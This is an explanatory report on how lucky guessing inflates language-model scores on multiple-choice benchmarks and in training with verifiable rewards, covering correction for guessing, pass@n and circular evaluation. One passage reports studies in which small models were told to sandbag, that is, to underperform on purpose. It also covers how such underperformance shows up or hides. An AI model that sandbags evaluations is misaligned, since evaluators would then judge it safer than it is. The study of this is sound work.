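# Lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests and training: how the number of options and the answer format change what a language model can win by chance

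## What can a model win by guessing, and how does the answer format set the amount?

A multiple-choice question asks the test-taker to pick one answer from a fixed list. Schools, universities and licensing boards use these questions because a machine can mark them quickly and without dispute. Researchers use them for the same reason to measure what language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) know and can work out, and some now also use them to train those models. But a test-taker who knows nothing will still get some questions right by guessing, and how many depends largely on the number of answers offered.

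Take the question of how many bones an adult human has. The textbook answer is 206. An examiner could put the question in any of these five ways:

| Format | What the test-taker sees | Success rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | "An adult human has 206 bones." True or false? | 50% |
| Four options | How many bones does an adult human have? 186, 206, 226 or 246? | 25% |
| Ten options | The same question with ten numbers to choose from | 10% |
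| Integer | The same question, to be answered with a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Free text | The same question and an empty line | Near zero |

The AIME, a well-known American mathematics contest for high-school students, uses the integer format for all 15 of its questions. Its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), tells students that they are very unlikely to get an answer right by guessing.

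Test designers call the text of a question the stem, the possible answers the options, and the wrong options distractors. If a question has k options and exactly one is right, a blind guess succeeds 1/k of the time. This rate is the format's chance level. True/false questions are the case k = 2. A lucky guess is a correct answer that does not come from knowledge or sound reasoning.

### Solving or guessing

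The simplest model of a test-taker has only two states. The test-taker solves a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on all the others. Of the questions left unsolved, a share 1/k come out right anyway, so the accuracy A is

A = p + (1 − p)/k.

Suppose a language model can solve 20 of 100 four-option questions. If it guesses on the other 80, it gets about 20 of those right and scores about 40%, with about half of its correct answers due to luck.

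Someone who sees only the score can run the calculation backwards. Solving the equation for p gives

p = (kA − 1)/(k − 1),

and the right-hand side is the corrected score. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for full marks. An accuracy of 40% on four options gives (4 × 0.4 − 1)/3, which is 20%. The same 40% on ten options gives (10 × 0.4 − 1)/9, or 33%, because luck had less to contribute. And 60% on a true/false test gives (2 × 0.6 − 1)/1, which is 20% again. A model with 60% on true/false questions and a model with 40% on four-option questions have therefore, on this account, solved the same share of their tests.

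The correction is much older than language models. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, set out the version that examiners of human students used: the number of right answers minus W/(k − 1), where W is the number of wrong ones. The reasoning is that on a five-option test every four wrong guesses point to one lucky guess that the examiner cannot see. A student with 25 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 13 blanks would then have guessed on 15 questions and got 3 of them by luck, which leaves 22 points. If nobody leaves a blank, dividing this result by the number of questions gives exactly the corrected score above. (Examiners who announce the deduction beforehand also change the incentive to guess, which is a separate use of the same arithmetic.)

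For language models, the main use of the correction is to put different formats on one scale. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, corrects its scores because it mixes formats, and half marks are no better than chance on an item with a 50% chance level but well above chance on a four-option item. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation of a public leaderboard for language models, gives the example of a reasoning test whose three parts have two, five and three options. The raw scores are 70%, 40% and 60%, which become 40, 25 and 40 after correction, so the first part's ten-point lead over the third disappears.

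When the number of options varies within a test, the correction has to be made question by question. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, gives 1 for a right answer and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options for that question. Hugging Face's leaderboard rounds every negative corrected score up to 0, whereas *FactoryBench* and *MuseBench* keep negative scores. Keeping them seems better, because a blind guesser will score slightly above chance on some parts of a test and slightly below on others, and if the negative scores all become zeros, the average will be positive.

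### Where the simple model fails

The psychometrician Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". The assumption fails most often because people have partial knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the right option can often rule out a wrong one and guess among the rest. Frary gives an example with 15 four-option questions, where a student doesn't know any of the answers but can eliminate one wrong option on each. The student gets 5 right and 10 wrong, and the formula awards 1⅔ points, while the expected score under the solve-or-guess model is 0.

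The gap grows quickly as the model gets better at eliminating options. A model that can't solve any of the questions but always discards two of four wrong options gets 50% raw accuracy and a corrected score of 33%. If it discards two of ten options, it gets only 12.5% raw and just under 3% corrected. The corrected score therefore measures success beyond blind guessing, not the share of questions the model could have answered without seeing the options. Frary makes the same point about human exams, where corrected scores do not match scores from comparable fill-in-the-blank tests.

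A test-taker who firmly believes a wrong option does worse on that question than one who guesses at random, so a model can score below chance on a test full of common misconceptions.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave language models the same questions with and without options. They used the accuracy without options as p in the solve-or-guess formula to predict the accuracy with options, and they call the difference between the real and predicted accuracy exploitation. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly in free text, the formula predicts 55% with four options. A real score of 65% would mean that the model gained ten percentage points by using the options in some way other than blind guessing, such as eliminating wrong answers or finding clues in the wording.

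The chance level of 1/k is also too low when one answer is correct more often than the others. It is the expected accuracy when guesses are spread evenly across the options, and always giving the most common answer does better. The accuracy of that constant answer is called the majority-label baseline. BoolQ is a collection of 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that "yes" is correct for 62% of them. A program that always answers "yes" therefore scores twelve percentage points above a coin flip, and under the correction formula it appears to have solved about a quarter of the questions. In two other datasets that Clark and colleagues looked at, "yes" was correct for 80% of the yes/no questions, so the baseline there is 80%.

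The same imbalance can also put a model's score below chance. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by removing noise step by step, reports a BoolQ accuracy below the chance level, at the rate that always answering "no" would give. On Clark and colleagues' figures, that rate is roughly 38%, which is 24 points lower than the rate for always answering "yes", though neither strategy requires any knowledge.

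Shuffling lettered options keeps a model from gaining much by always choosing the same letter. On the shuffled four-option test in *ViSTA* (2026), a study of models that interpret patients' monitoring data, always choosing the letter that was most often right in the training questions scored 25.55% on average, against 25% for random guessing. Across the test's categories, which had 200 questions each, this strategy scored between 21% and 30.5%, about the spread expected from chance.

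The "near zero" for free text in the table assumes that any answer is possible, but real questions narrow the choices. If the answer must be a country, a blind pick from about 200 succeeds 0.5% of the time. If it must be a year in the twentieth century, the rate is 1%, ten times that of the AIME format. Guessing works even better when some answers are much more common than others. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, examined a large set of questions about photographs that called for short free-text answers. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further scored 87%. The best model that saw the photographs scored 60% on the whole set, but a model that read only the questions scored 48%, so most of the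 60% could come from knowing which answers are common.

Lenient marking also raises the chance level. *FactoryBench* accepts numeric answers within a margin, and its designers chose the margin so that a random number does as well as a random pick from four options. The expected score from an uninformed answer is therefore a better guide to what guessing can win than the number of possible answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a marking scheme for test tasks that treats guessing as a moderate problem once uninformed or half-informed guesses pass at least 10% of the time, whatever the format, so a ten-option question just meets this threshold.

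### How language models meet these formats

Three multiple-choice tests are common in language model research. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the oldest, MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The model wrote no reasoning. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as its choice. Three of the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the 25% expected from blind guessing. The largest scored 43.9%, or 25% after correction for guessing.

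MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, used GPT-4-Turbo to write the extra distractors and asked experts to remove any that were in fact correct. These removals left only 83% of the 12,032 questions with all ten options, and the average is 9.47. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic, a user of Hugging Face's leaderboard, noticed that it corrected every score for guessing as though all questions had ten options. The other 17% have between three and nine, and must average about seven to produce the overall figure of 9.47, so the true chance level is around 11%. The error is small, but it inflates weak models' scores slightly more than strong models' scores.

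GPQA has four options and much harder questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a web search. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% (12% after correcting for guessing), even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. Specialists scored 65%. Researchers mostly use its hardest part, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. Vals AI's leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a best score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores are near the maximum. Correcting for guessing lowers that best score only to 93.9%. Guessing inflates scores most for weak models and on hard tests.

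Models now usually write out their reasoning before stating a final answer. A program then extracts that answer and compares it with the key, ignoring the reasoning. The extraction step can also change the score expected from guessing. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues' program picks an option at random if it finds no answer in the text, so a garbled response still gets the chance score on average. On GPQA Diamond, the research group Epoch AI gives no points unless the response contains a letter in the prescribed form, and three older models scored 13% to 15%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

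Training can use the same kind of check. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, and an update makes the attempts that earned a high reward more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a simple program gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 if it is not. The fixed reward is typically 1, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes, and some developers use −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer.

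The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with reasoning followed by a final answer. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared each attempt's reward with the average of the 16 and reinforced the attempts above it. The developers also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but did not constrain what the reasoning said. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule for multiple choice. The model reasons and picks an option, and the reward is 1 if the option is right, whether or not the reasoning made sense.

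Blind guessing therefore succeeds as often in training as it does on the exam. Suppose a model cannot solve a question and guesses at random in each of 16 attempts. With four options, about four of the attempts will earn the full reward. With ten options, one or two will. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, the model would need about sixty such questions, with 16 attempts at each, to expect one reward by luck.

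## How does guessing distort a test score?

Guessing raises a test score and makes it less reliable. The correction for guessing offsets the rise, which is predictable on average, but it can't remove the unreliability, because nobody can tell how lucky one test-taker was on one occasion.

The model that solves 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 80 gets 20 of those guesses right on average, with a standard deviation of almost four. Its score will therefore usually fall between 32% and 48%. Correcting for guessing turns those two scores into 9% and 31%, although the model solved 20% of the questions both times.

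### How many more questions a guessable format needs

Suppose the N questions of a test are a random draw from a large pool, and the model answers each one correctly with probability A. The variance of its raw accuracy is then A(1 − A)/N. The corrected score, (kA − 1)/(k − 1), multiplies the accuracy by k/(k − 1) and subtracts a constant. Subtracting a constant leaves the variance alone, while multiplying by a factor multiplies the variance by the square of that factor. The corrected score therefore has the variance

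(k/(k − 1))² · A(1 − A)/N.

Under the solve-or-guess model, A equals p + (1 − p)/k, and the expression simplifies to

[p(1 − p) + (1 − p)/(k − 1)]/N.

The term p(1 − p) comes from the draw of questions. If a model can solve 20% of the pool, a given test may include a few more or a few less of those questions than expected, even without guessing. The term (1 − p)/(k − 1) comes from luck in guessing, and it shrinks as the number of options grows. For a model with p = 20% on a four-option test, the draw of questions contributes 0.16 and guessing contributes 0.27.

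The table gives the number of questions needed to reduce the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) to two percentage points when p is 20%.

| Format | Expected raw accuracy | Variance × N | Questions needed | Compared with no guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 60% | 0.96 | 2,400 | 6 times |
| Four options | 40% | 0.43 | 1,067 | 2.7 times |
| Ten options | 28% | 0.25 | 622 | 1.6 times |
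| No lucky guesses | 20% | 0.16 | 400 | 1 |

The ratio in the last column is 1 + 1/((k − 1)p), so it is much higher for weaker models. At p = 80%, a true/false test needs 2.25 times as many questions as a test without guessing, and a four-option test needs 1.4 times as many. At p = 5%, the figures are 21 and 7.7. Guessing adds the most error to scores on small, hard tests. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a model that can solve 20% of such questions gets a corrected score with a standard error of 4.6 points, against 2.8 points if it could not guess.

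### Averaging tests with different numbers of options

If every question on a test has the same number of options, correcting for guessing never changes the order of two models. It multiplies the gap between their scores and the noise in that gap by the same factor. The correction can change the order when someone averages scores from several tests.

Suppose model X scores 60% on a true/false test and 40% on a ten-option test, while model Y scores 68% and 30%. X has the higher raw average, 50% to 49%. Corrected for guessing, X's scores are 20% and 33%, and Y's are 36% and 22%, so Y has the higher average, 29% to 27%. Y's eight-point lead on the true/false test corresponds to a 16-point lead in the share of questions solved, while X's ten-point lead on the ten-option test corresponds to a lead of only 11 points.

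Hugging Face switched its Open LLM Leaderboard to scores corrected for guessing because raw scores misrepresented how hard the tests were. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that, on raw averages, MMLU-Pro looked like one of the two hardest of the leaderboard's six tests. GPQA was harder, since most models scored close to chance on it, but with only four options per question, guessing earned them a higher score there than on MMLU-Pro.

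The post's example of a changed ranking is less convincing. One model scores 0% on a free-text test and 52% on a two-option test, and a second scores 10% and 40%. The first model leads on the raw averages, 26% to 25%, but Hugging Face puts the second ahead after correction. The corrected two-option scores are 4% and −20%, so the order reverses only because the leaderboard turns negative scores into zeros. If it kept them, the averages would be 2% and −5%, and the first model would stay ahead. Hugging Face treats the 40% as an unlucky random score, which is plausible on a test of 50 questions but hardly believable on one of 500.

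Averaging corrected scores also gives the tests with the noisiest scores the most influence, because the correction doubles every difference on a true/false test but increases differences on a ten-option test by only a ninth. Designers can offset this by giving the noisier tests more questions or less weight.

The Open LLM Leaderboard no longer runs; the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced its retirement in March 2025. The discussion in which ekurtic had proposed correcting MMLU-Pro in groups of questions with equal k was closed for inactivity. Corrected scores are still used elsewhere, for instance in *MuseBench* and *FactoryBench*. CORE, which combines 22 evaluations of language models, sets random guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 1, according to the documentation page *core metric*. Andrej Karpathy uses it as the target for nanochat, a project for training small language models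 cheaply. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that nanochat passed the CORE score of OpenAI's GPT-2, 0.257, after about three hours of training, which cost about $73. Vals AI's leaderboard page for GPQA Diamond lists raw accuracy, without a correction for guessing.

### Telling a score from chance

A model that gets 30 of 100 four-option questions right may know something, or it may have been lucky. To judge this, we can calculate how often a blind guesser would do at least as well. The number of right answers in N blind guesses follows a binomial distribution with success rate 1/k, where k is the number of options. A blind guesser would get 30 or more of these 100 questions right about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

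Researchers commonly look for a score that guessing alone would reach less than 5% of the time. On 100 questions, the lowest such score is 59 with two options, 33 with four and 16 with ten. Corrected for guessing, these scores become 18%, 11% and 7%. A model that solves 10% of the questions and guesses the rest would average 55 right answers on the two-option test, below the 59 required, and 19 on the ten-option test, above the 16 required.

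On a very large test, a score can be significantly above chance and still show little or no knowledge. With 15,908 questions, as in MMLU, a blind guesser's standard error is about a third of a percentage point, so a score of 26% would be significantly above chance. But corrected for guessing, that score is only 1.3%, and a model with no knowledge could reach it if the answer key were slightly uneven.

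### The best of many prompts or models

The 5% rule works for a single score, but researchers often try many versions of a prompt (the instructions and examples that come before the question) and report the best result. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) argue that this result should be compared with the best score from an equal number of random guessers.

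If one guesser scores below a threshold with probability F, then t independent guessers all do so with probability Fᵗ, and at least one reaches the threshold with probability 1 − Fᵗ. On 100 two-option questions, a single guesser gets 59 or more right 4.4% of the time. Among ten guessers, at least one does so 36% of the time, and the threshold must rise to 64 to keep the chance that any of them reaches it under 5%. The best score among ten guessers averages 57.5%, and Yauney and Mimno propose using this average as the baseline instead of 50%. The problem is much smaller on longer tests. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

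The experiments covered six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to run on small hardware, and 16 multiple-choice tasks of up to 200 questions each. Most tasks were tested with 200 different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The best set beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255, or 22%, it did not beat the best of equally many random guessers. Beating this higher baseline was also a better predictor of whether the best prompt would beat chance on new questions.

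The calculation assumes that the guessers are independent. Different prompts often lead the same model to the same answers, so 200 prompts probably amount to fewer than 200 independent guessers, and the threshold may be a little too high. The calculation also applies only to the questions the researchers used to make their choice, so a score on new questions doesn't need this adjustment.

Selection also inflates scores that are well above chance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards, where the top model tends to be both good and lucky. They drew many random samples of a test's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full test. They adjusted this excess for sample size and used it to estimate how much the real leaderboard overstates its leader's score.

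On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 models both scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 new records on that leaderboard in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Blind guessing contributes almost nothing to scores on programming tasks, so the luck there comes mostly from which tasks the test happens to contain. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses would also contribute.

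### What a score below chance shows

Suppose a test-taker gets 35 of 100 two-option questions right. A blind guesser does that badly less than 0.2% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Reversing every answer would give a score of 65%, so the answers contain information about which options are right. The test-taker may hold systematic misconceptions, may be choosing the same option every time on a test where the other option is correct more often, or may be recognising right answers and avoiding them.

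Neuropsychologists use this inference to detect patients who fake or exaggerate a disability. They can choose questions that rule out misconceptions, such as which of two pictures the patient saw a few minutes earlier. Someone with a genuine memory disorder should get about half of these right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a score far below half on such tests as a near-certain sign of deliberate failure. But few people who fake a disability score that low, so a score near 50% doesn't rule out faking, and clinicians combine several tests.

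Evaluators who test language models for dangerous abilities face a similar problem, because a model that underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would look safer than it is. Cacioli told three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to underperform on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, with 500 questions in each of four subjects. The lowest of the 12 scores, one for each model in each subject, was 15.6%, which is above the 10% expected by chance.

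The instruction had little effect on two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Llama-3-8B followed it, and its accuracy in economics fell from 49% to 30%, but it did this by favouring the letters E and F, whatever answers they stood for. Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers, since their economics scores dropped to 2.4% and 3% when Cacioli asked them to choose the option least likely to be correct.

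In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter stood for a different answer. Given the same instruction to underperform, Llama still chose E about half the time. It scored 72% on questions where E was correct and 4% on those where A was, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. The unusual concentration on a few letters would have revealed that this model was underperforming, even though its total score never fell below chance. This evidence comes from one small model that was explicitly told to underperform. A more capable model could avoid the right answers whatever their letter, or spread its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

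True/false questions are the worst multiple-choice format for measuring what someone knows, but the best for exposing someone who hides it. On a 100-question true/false test, a test-taker who knows 30% of the answers, deliberately gets those wrong and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 35%, which is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. With ten options per question, the expected score is 7%, and a blind guesser scores that low or lower about 21% of the time.

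### One success in many attempts

Language models usually produce a different answer each time they run, so researchers also measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. This score is usually called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Because k is the number of options in this report, we write the score as pass@n, where n is the number of attempts. According to *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), the measure was first meant for computer programs, which are almost impossible to get right by luck.

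With k options, a blind guess fails with probability 1 − 1/k. All n independent guesses fail with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

| Format | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
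| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 64% |

Correcting for guessing helps little when a model gets many attempts at each question. On a four-option test with eight attempts, guessing alone scores about 90%, which leaves only 10 points to measure skill, and stretching those 10 points to the full scale multiplies the noise by ten. With enough attempts, guessing can succeed even on the AIME, where answers are integers. A model that could narrow each answer down to 50 candidates would succeed 73% of the time with 64 guesses.

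These numbers bear on a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison by Yue and colleagues of trained models with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both were given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. But if many of the base models' successes after repeated attempts were lucky guesses, the comparison would be weak evidence of what either model can work out.

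Some researchers respond by restricting how they use pass@n. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a training method, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@n comparison because guesses over a small set of answers inflate the score. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports results for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, but interprets the 256-attempt result only alongside the single-attempt result because the two can move in opposite directions. Neither restriction prevents lucky guesses on open-ended questions. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that pass@n can be heavily inflated on the 2025 AIME problems. Its evidence is a set of attempts in which the probability of reaching the right answer jumps only late in the written reasoning, as one would expect if the model had guessed.

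Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure called Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a set share τ of the attempts succeed. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* had introduced a similar measure a year earlier. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. If one success in many attempts is enough, the first model's score approaches 100% and the second's stays at 50%. If 80% of the attempts must succeed, the first model's score falls to 0% and the second's is still 50%.

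One test set contains probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but just 64 blind guesses among 30 values would include the right answer 89% of the time. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training material, the base model solved 15% at a threshold of τ = 0.2 and 1% at 0.8. Training with GRPO raised these shares to 23% and 12%.

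The threshold τ has to be well above the chance level to screen out guessing. At τ = 0.2, a blind guesser would pass most four-option questions, because about a quarter of its attempts succeed. Consistently correct answers don't prove knowledge either, because a model that picks option C in every attempt will pass any threshold on about a quarter of four-option questions, unless the examiner reshuffles the options between attempts.

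Wen and colleagues use a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its final answer is right and a second model approves the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written out in the attempt. They compared a base model of 32 billion parameters with a trained version on AIME problems, using up to 1,024 attempts. The base model caught up on plain pass@n, which checks only the final answer, but the trained model stayed ahead throughout on CoT-Pass@K. The researchers also read many solutions themselves and confirmed that the base model often reached right answers by flawed steps.

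The measure depends on a judge that detects flawed steps. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether judges do this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and showed them to three judges, including the 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge approved.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
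|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's approval. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning, which leaves an answer much like a lucky guess, lowered approval by only three to eight points. For DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, approval depended mainly on whether the final answer agreed with the text before it. The original judge also approved most wrong answers.

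With 64 attempts, requiring approved reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models, the family Wen and colleagues had studied, by 19.7 points on average. It lowered the scores of newer models of up to 9 billion parameters by 4.1 points. The newer models may reason better, but this can't be established with a judge that overlooks damaged steps. The large gap for the older models probably reflects bad reasoning in part, since Wen and colleagues found bad reasoning when they read solutions themselves, but the gap's exact size is doubtful. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a judge first publish how often it approves solutions with a right answer and deliberately broken reasoning.

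## How far can chance success be cut while keeping fixed options?

With fixed options, test designers can reduce chance success by offering more options or by awarding a point only when several answers are all right. Requiring several right answers usually cuts chance success further, but it also lowers the score of a test-taker who knows the material and occasionally slips. The last column of the table is for a test-taker who gets each answer right 90% of the time, with independent slips.

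| Design | Right answers needed for a point | Blind guess | 90% right on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Ten options | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Two pictures, each with the same two yes/no questions | 4 | 6.25% | 66% |
| Five options, select all that apply | 5 (one per option) | 3.2% | 59% |
| Four options, shown in every rotation | 4 | 0.4% | 66% |

### More options

Adding options yields rapidly smaller reductions in the chance level. Going from two options to four lowers it by 25 points, from four to ten by 15, and from ten to 100 by nine. To measure a model that solves 20% of the questions with a standard error of two points, a test would need 420 questions with 100 options each, or 622 with ten.

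MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten. Its scores are also less sensitive to prompt wording. Wang and colleagues found that they varied by about 2% across 24 prompt styles, compared with 4–5% on MMLU. But they had also removed trivial and faulty questions and added harder ones, so the extra options may not be the only reason for the smaller variation.

A similar change took place in tests of reward models, which score the responses of other language models, usually to steer their training. *RewardBench* (2024) used pairs of responses, so its chance level was 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, put one right response among three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Their reasons are that a lower baseline leaves more room for improvement and makes scores near the baseline more robust. (One of the test's six parts covers questions with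 several right answers and uses a different score.)

The benefit shows in the part on following precise instructions, where three of the leading reward models scored 41.9% on 160 prompts, about five standard errors above chance. If each prompt had only two options, a model that solved the same share of prompts without guessing would score about 61%, less than three standard errors above 50%.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop. A model that solves 80% of the prompts and guesses on the rest would score 90% when choosing between two responses and 85% when choosing among four, a difference of only 5 points. The rest of the drop probably comes from harder prompts and from the two extra wrong responses, either of which the model might wrongly prefer.

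Someone has to write the extra options and check that they are wrong. These options can also contain clues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model that picked the right option for 41% of MMLU-Pro questions without seeing them.

Tests with very long option lists may also measure how well a model handles long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models with up to 640 options and found that accuracy kept falling as options were added, even when the models reasoned step by step or criticised their own answers. Some decline is inevitable because each new distractor is another chance to go wrong. But when the model Llama-3.1-8B was given longer lists, the score it gave the right option fell much faster than the score it gave the distractors, so the longer lists seem to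 have made the answer harder to recognise.

The effect of adding options depends on the model and the task. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro preview scored 99.98% with four options and 98.98% with 100. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared five options with eleven. On school mathematics problems, the difference was not significant for GPT-4o and the Llama models, perhaps because they worked out the number before looking for it in the list. On a second set of reasoning problems, the difference was significant for every model.

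### The same question in every rotation

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models understand images, using 3,217 questions with two to four options each. It introduced circular evaluation, which shows the model a question with k options k times, moving the options along one place each time so that the right answer appears once under every letter. The model gets the point only if it is right every time. Liu and colleagues used this method because blind guessing can hide differences between models and because many models favour a particular letter.

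A model that always answers "B" never passes, because the right answer is under B in only one of the rotations. A model that guesses at random each time passes a question with k options with probability (1/k)ᵏ, which is 1 in 256 for four options, 1 in 27 for three, and 1 in 4 for two. The method therefore offers much less protection on questions with few options.

OpenFlamingo v2, a weak model, scored 36.7% when it saw each question once and 2.6% under circular evaluation. GPT-4v, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. The method also widened the gap between two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5 from 2.1 points to 4.7. Recent work such as *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) still uses circular evaluation for MMBench scores.

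Circular evaluation gives a more precise score than correcting for guessing, because repeated presentation reveals which right answers were lucky, while the correction subtracts only the average amount of luck. For a model that solves 20% of four-option questions and makes fresh guesses on the rest, circular evaluation would need about 410 questions to reach a standard error of two percentage points, compared with 1,067 when the model sees each question once and the score is corrected.

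Circular evaluation asks each question up to four times, but Liu and colleagues stop at the first wrong answer. A guesser then gives only 1.3 answers per question on average, and this weak model gives about 760 answers across the 410 questions, fewer than if it were asked more questions once each. A model that solves 80% has to answer most questions four times, so it gives about 1,400 answers under circular evaluation, compared with 570 if it were asked more questions once each.

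These calculations assume that the model guesses independently each time the options are rotated, but real models often don't. A model that always prefers the most plausible-sounding answer will pick it wherever it appears in the list. If that answer is right for a quarter of the questions, the model will pass a quarter of them, with or without rotation.

Results in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that some guesses still succeed. The table shows scores on MMSI, a four-option test of spatial reasoning across several images. The middle column shows the average score after the usual correction for guessing.

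| Model | Average over all rotations | The same, corrected for guessing | Right in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.4% | 21.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.2% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 29.2% | 5.6% | 9.8% |

If the models either solved a question or made a fresh guess in each rotation, the last two columns would differ by less than half a point. They differ by about four points for all three models, probably because the models tend to choose the same answer when its position changes, even on questions they can't solve, and that answer is sometimes right.

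Cai and colleagues decided against circular evaluation for most of their work because it multiplies the cost and left the ranking of models broadly the same. But they compared only three sizes of GPT-5, which are far apart in ability, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the method would rank models that are closer in ability.

The rule is harsher for questions with more options. A model that is right 90% of the time on each presentation passes 66% of four-option questions, 48% of seven-option questions and 35% of ten-option questions. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of how models understand Japanese comics, has questions with up to seven options. It adds a second score for those with more than four, counting a question as solved if the right answer is the model's most frequent answer across the rotations. A model can then make some slips and still pass, but most of the protection against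 guessing is lost. With seven options, a blind guesser is equally likely to give any of them most often, so the chance level is back to just under one in seven.

### Groups of items with opposite answers

Designers can stop a model from passing by repeating one answer if they write items that look alike but have different answers. *NaturalBench* (2024) does this with photographs. Each group has two similar pictures and two questions, and each question has a different right answer for each picture. A model that ignores the pictures will answer a question the same way both times and get one of them wrong.

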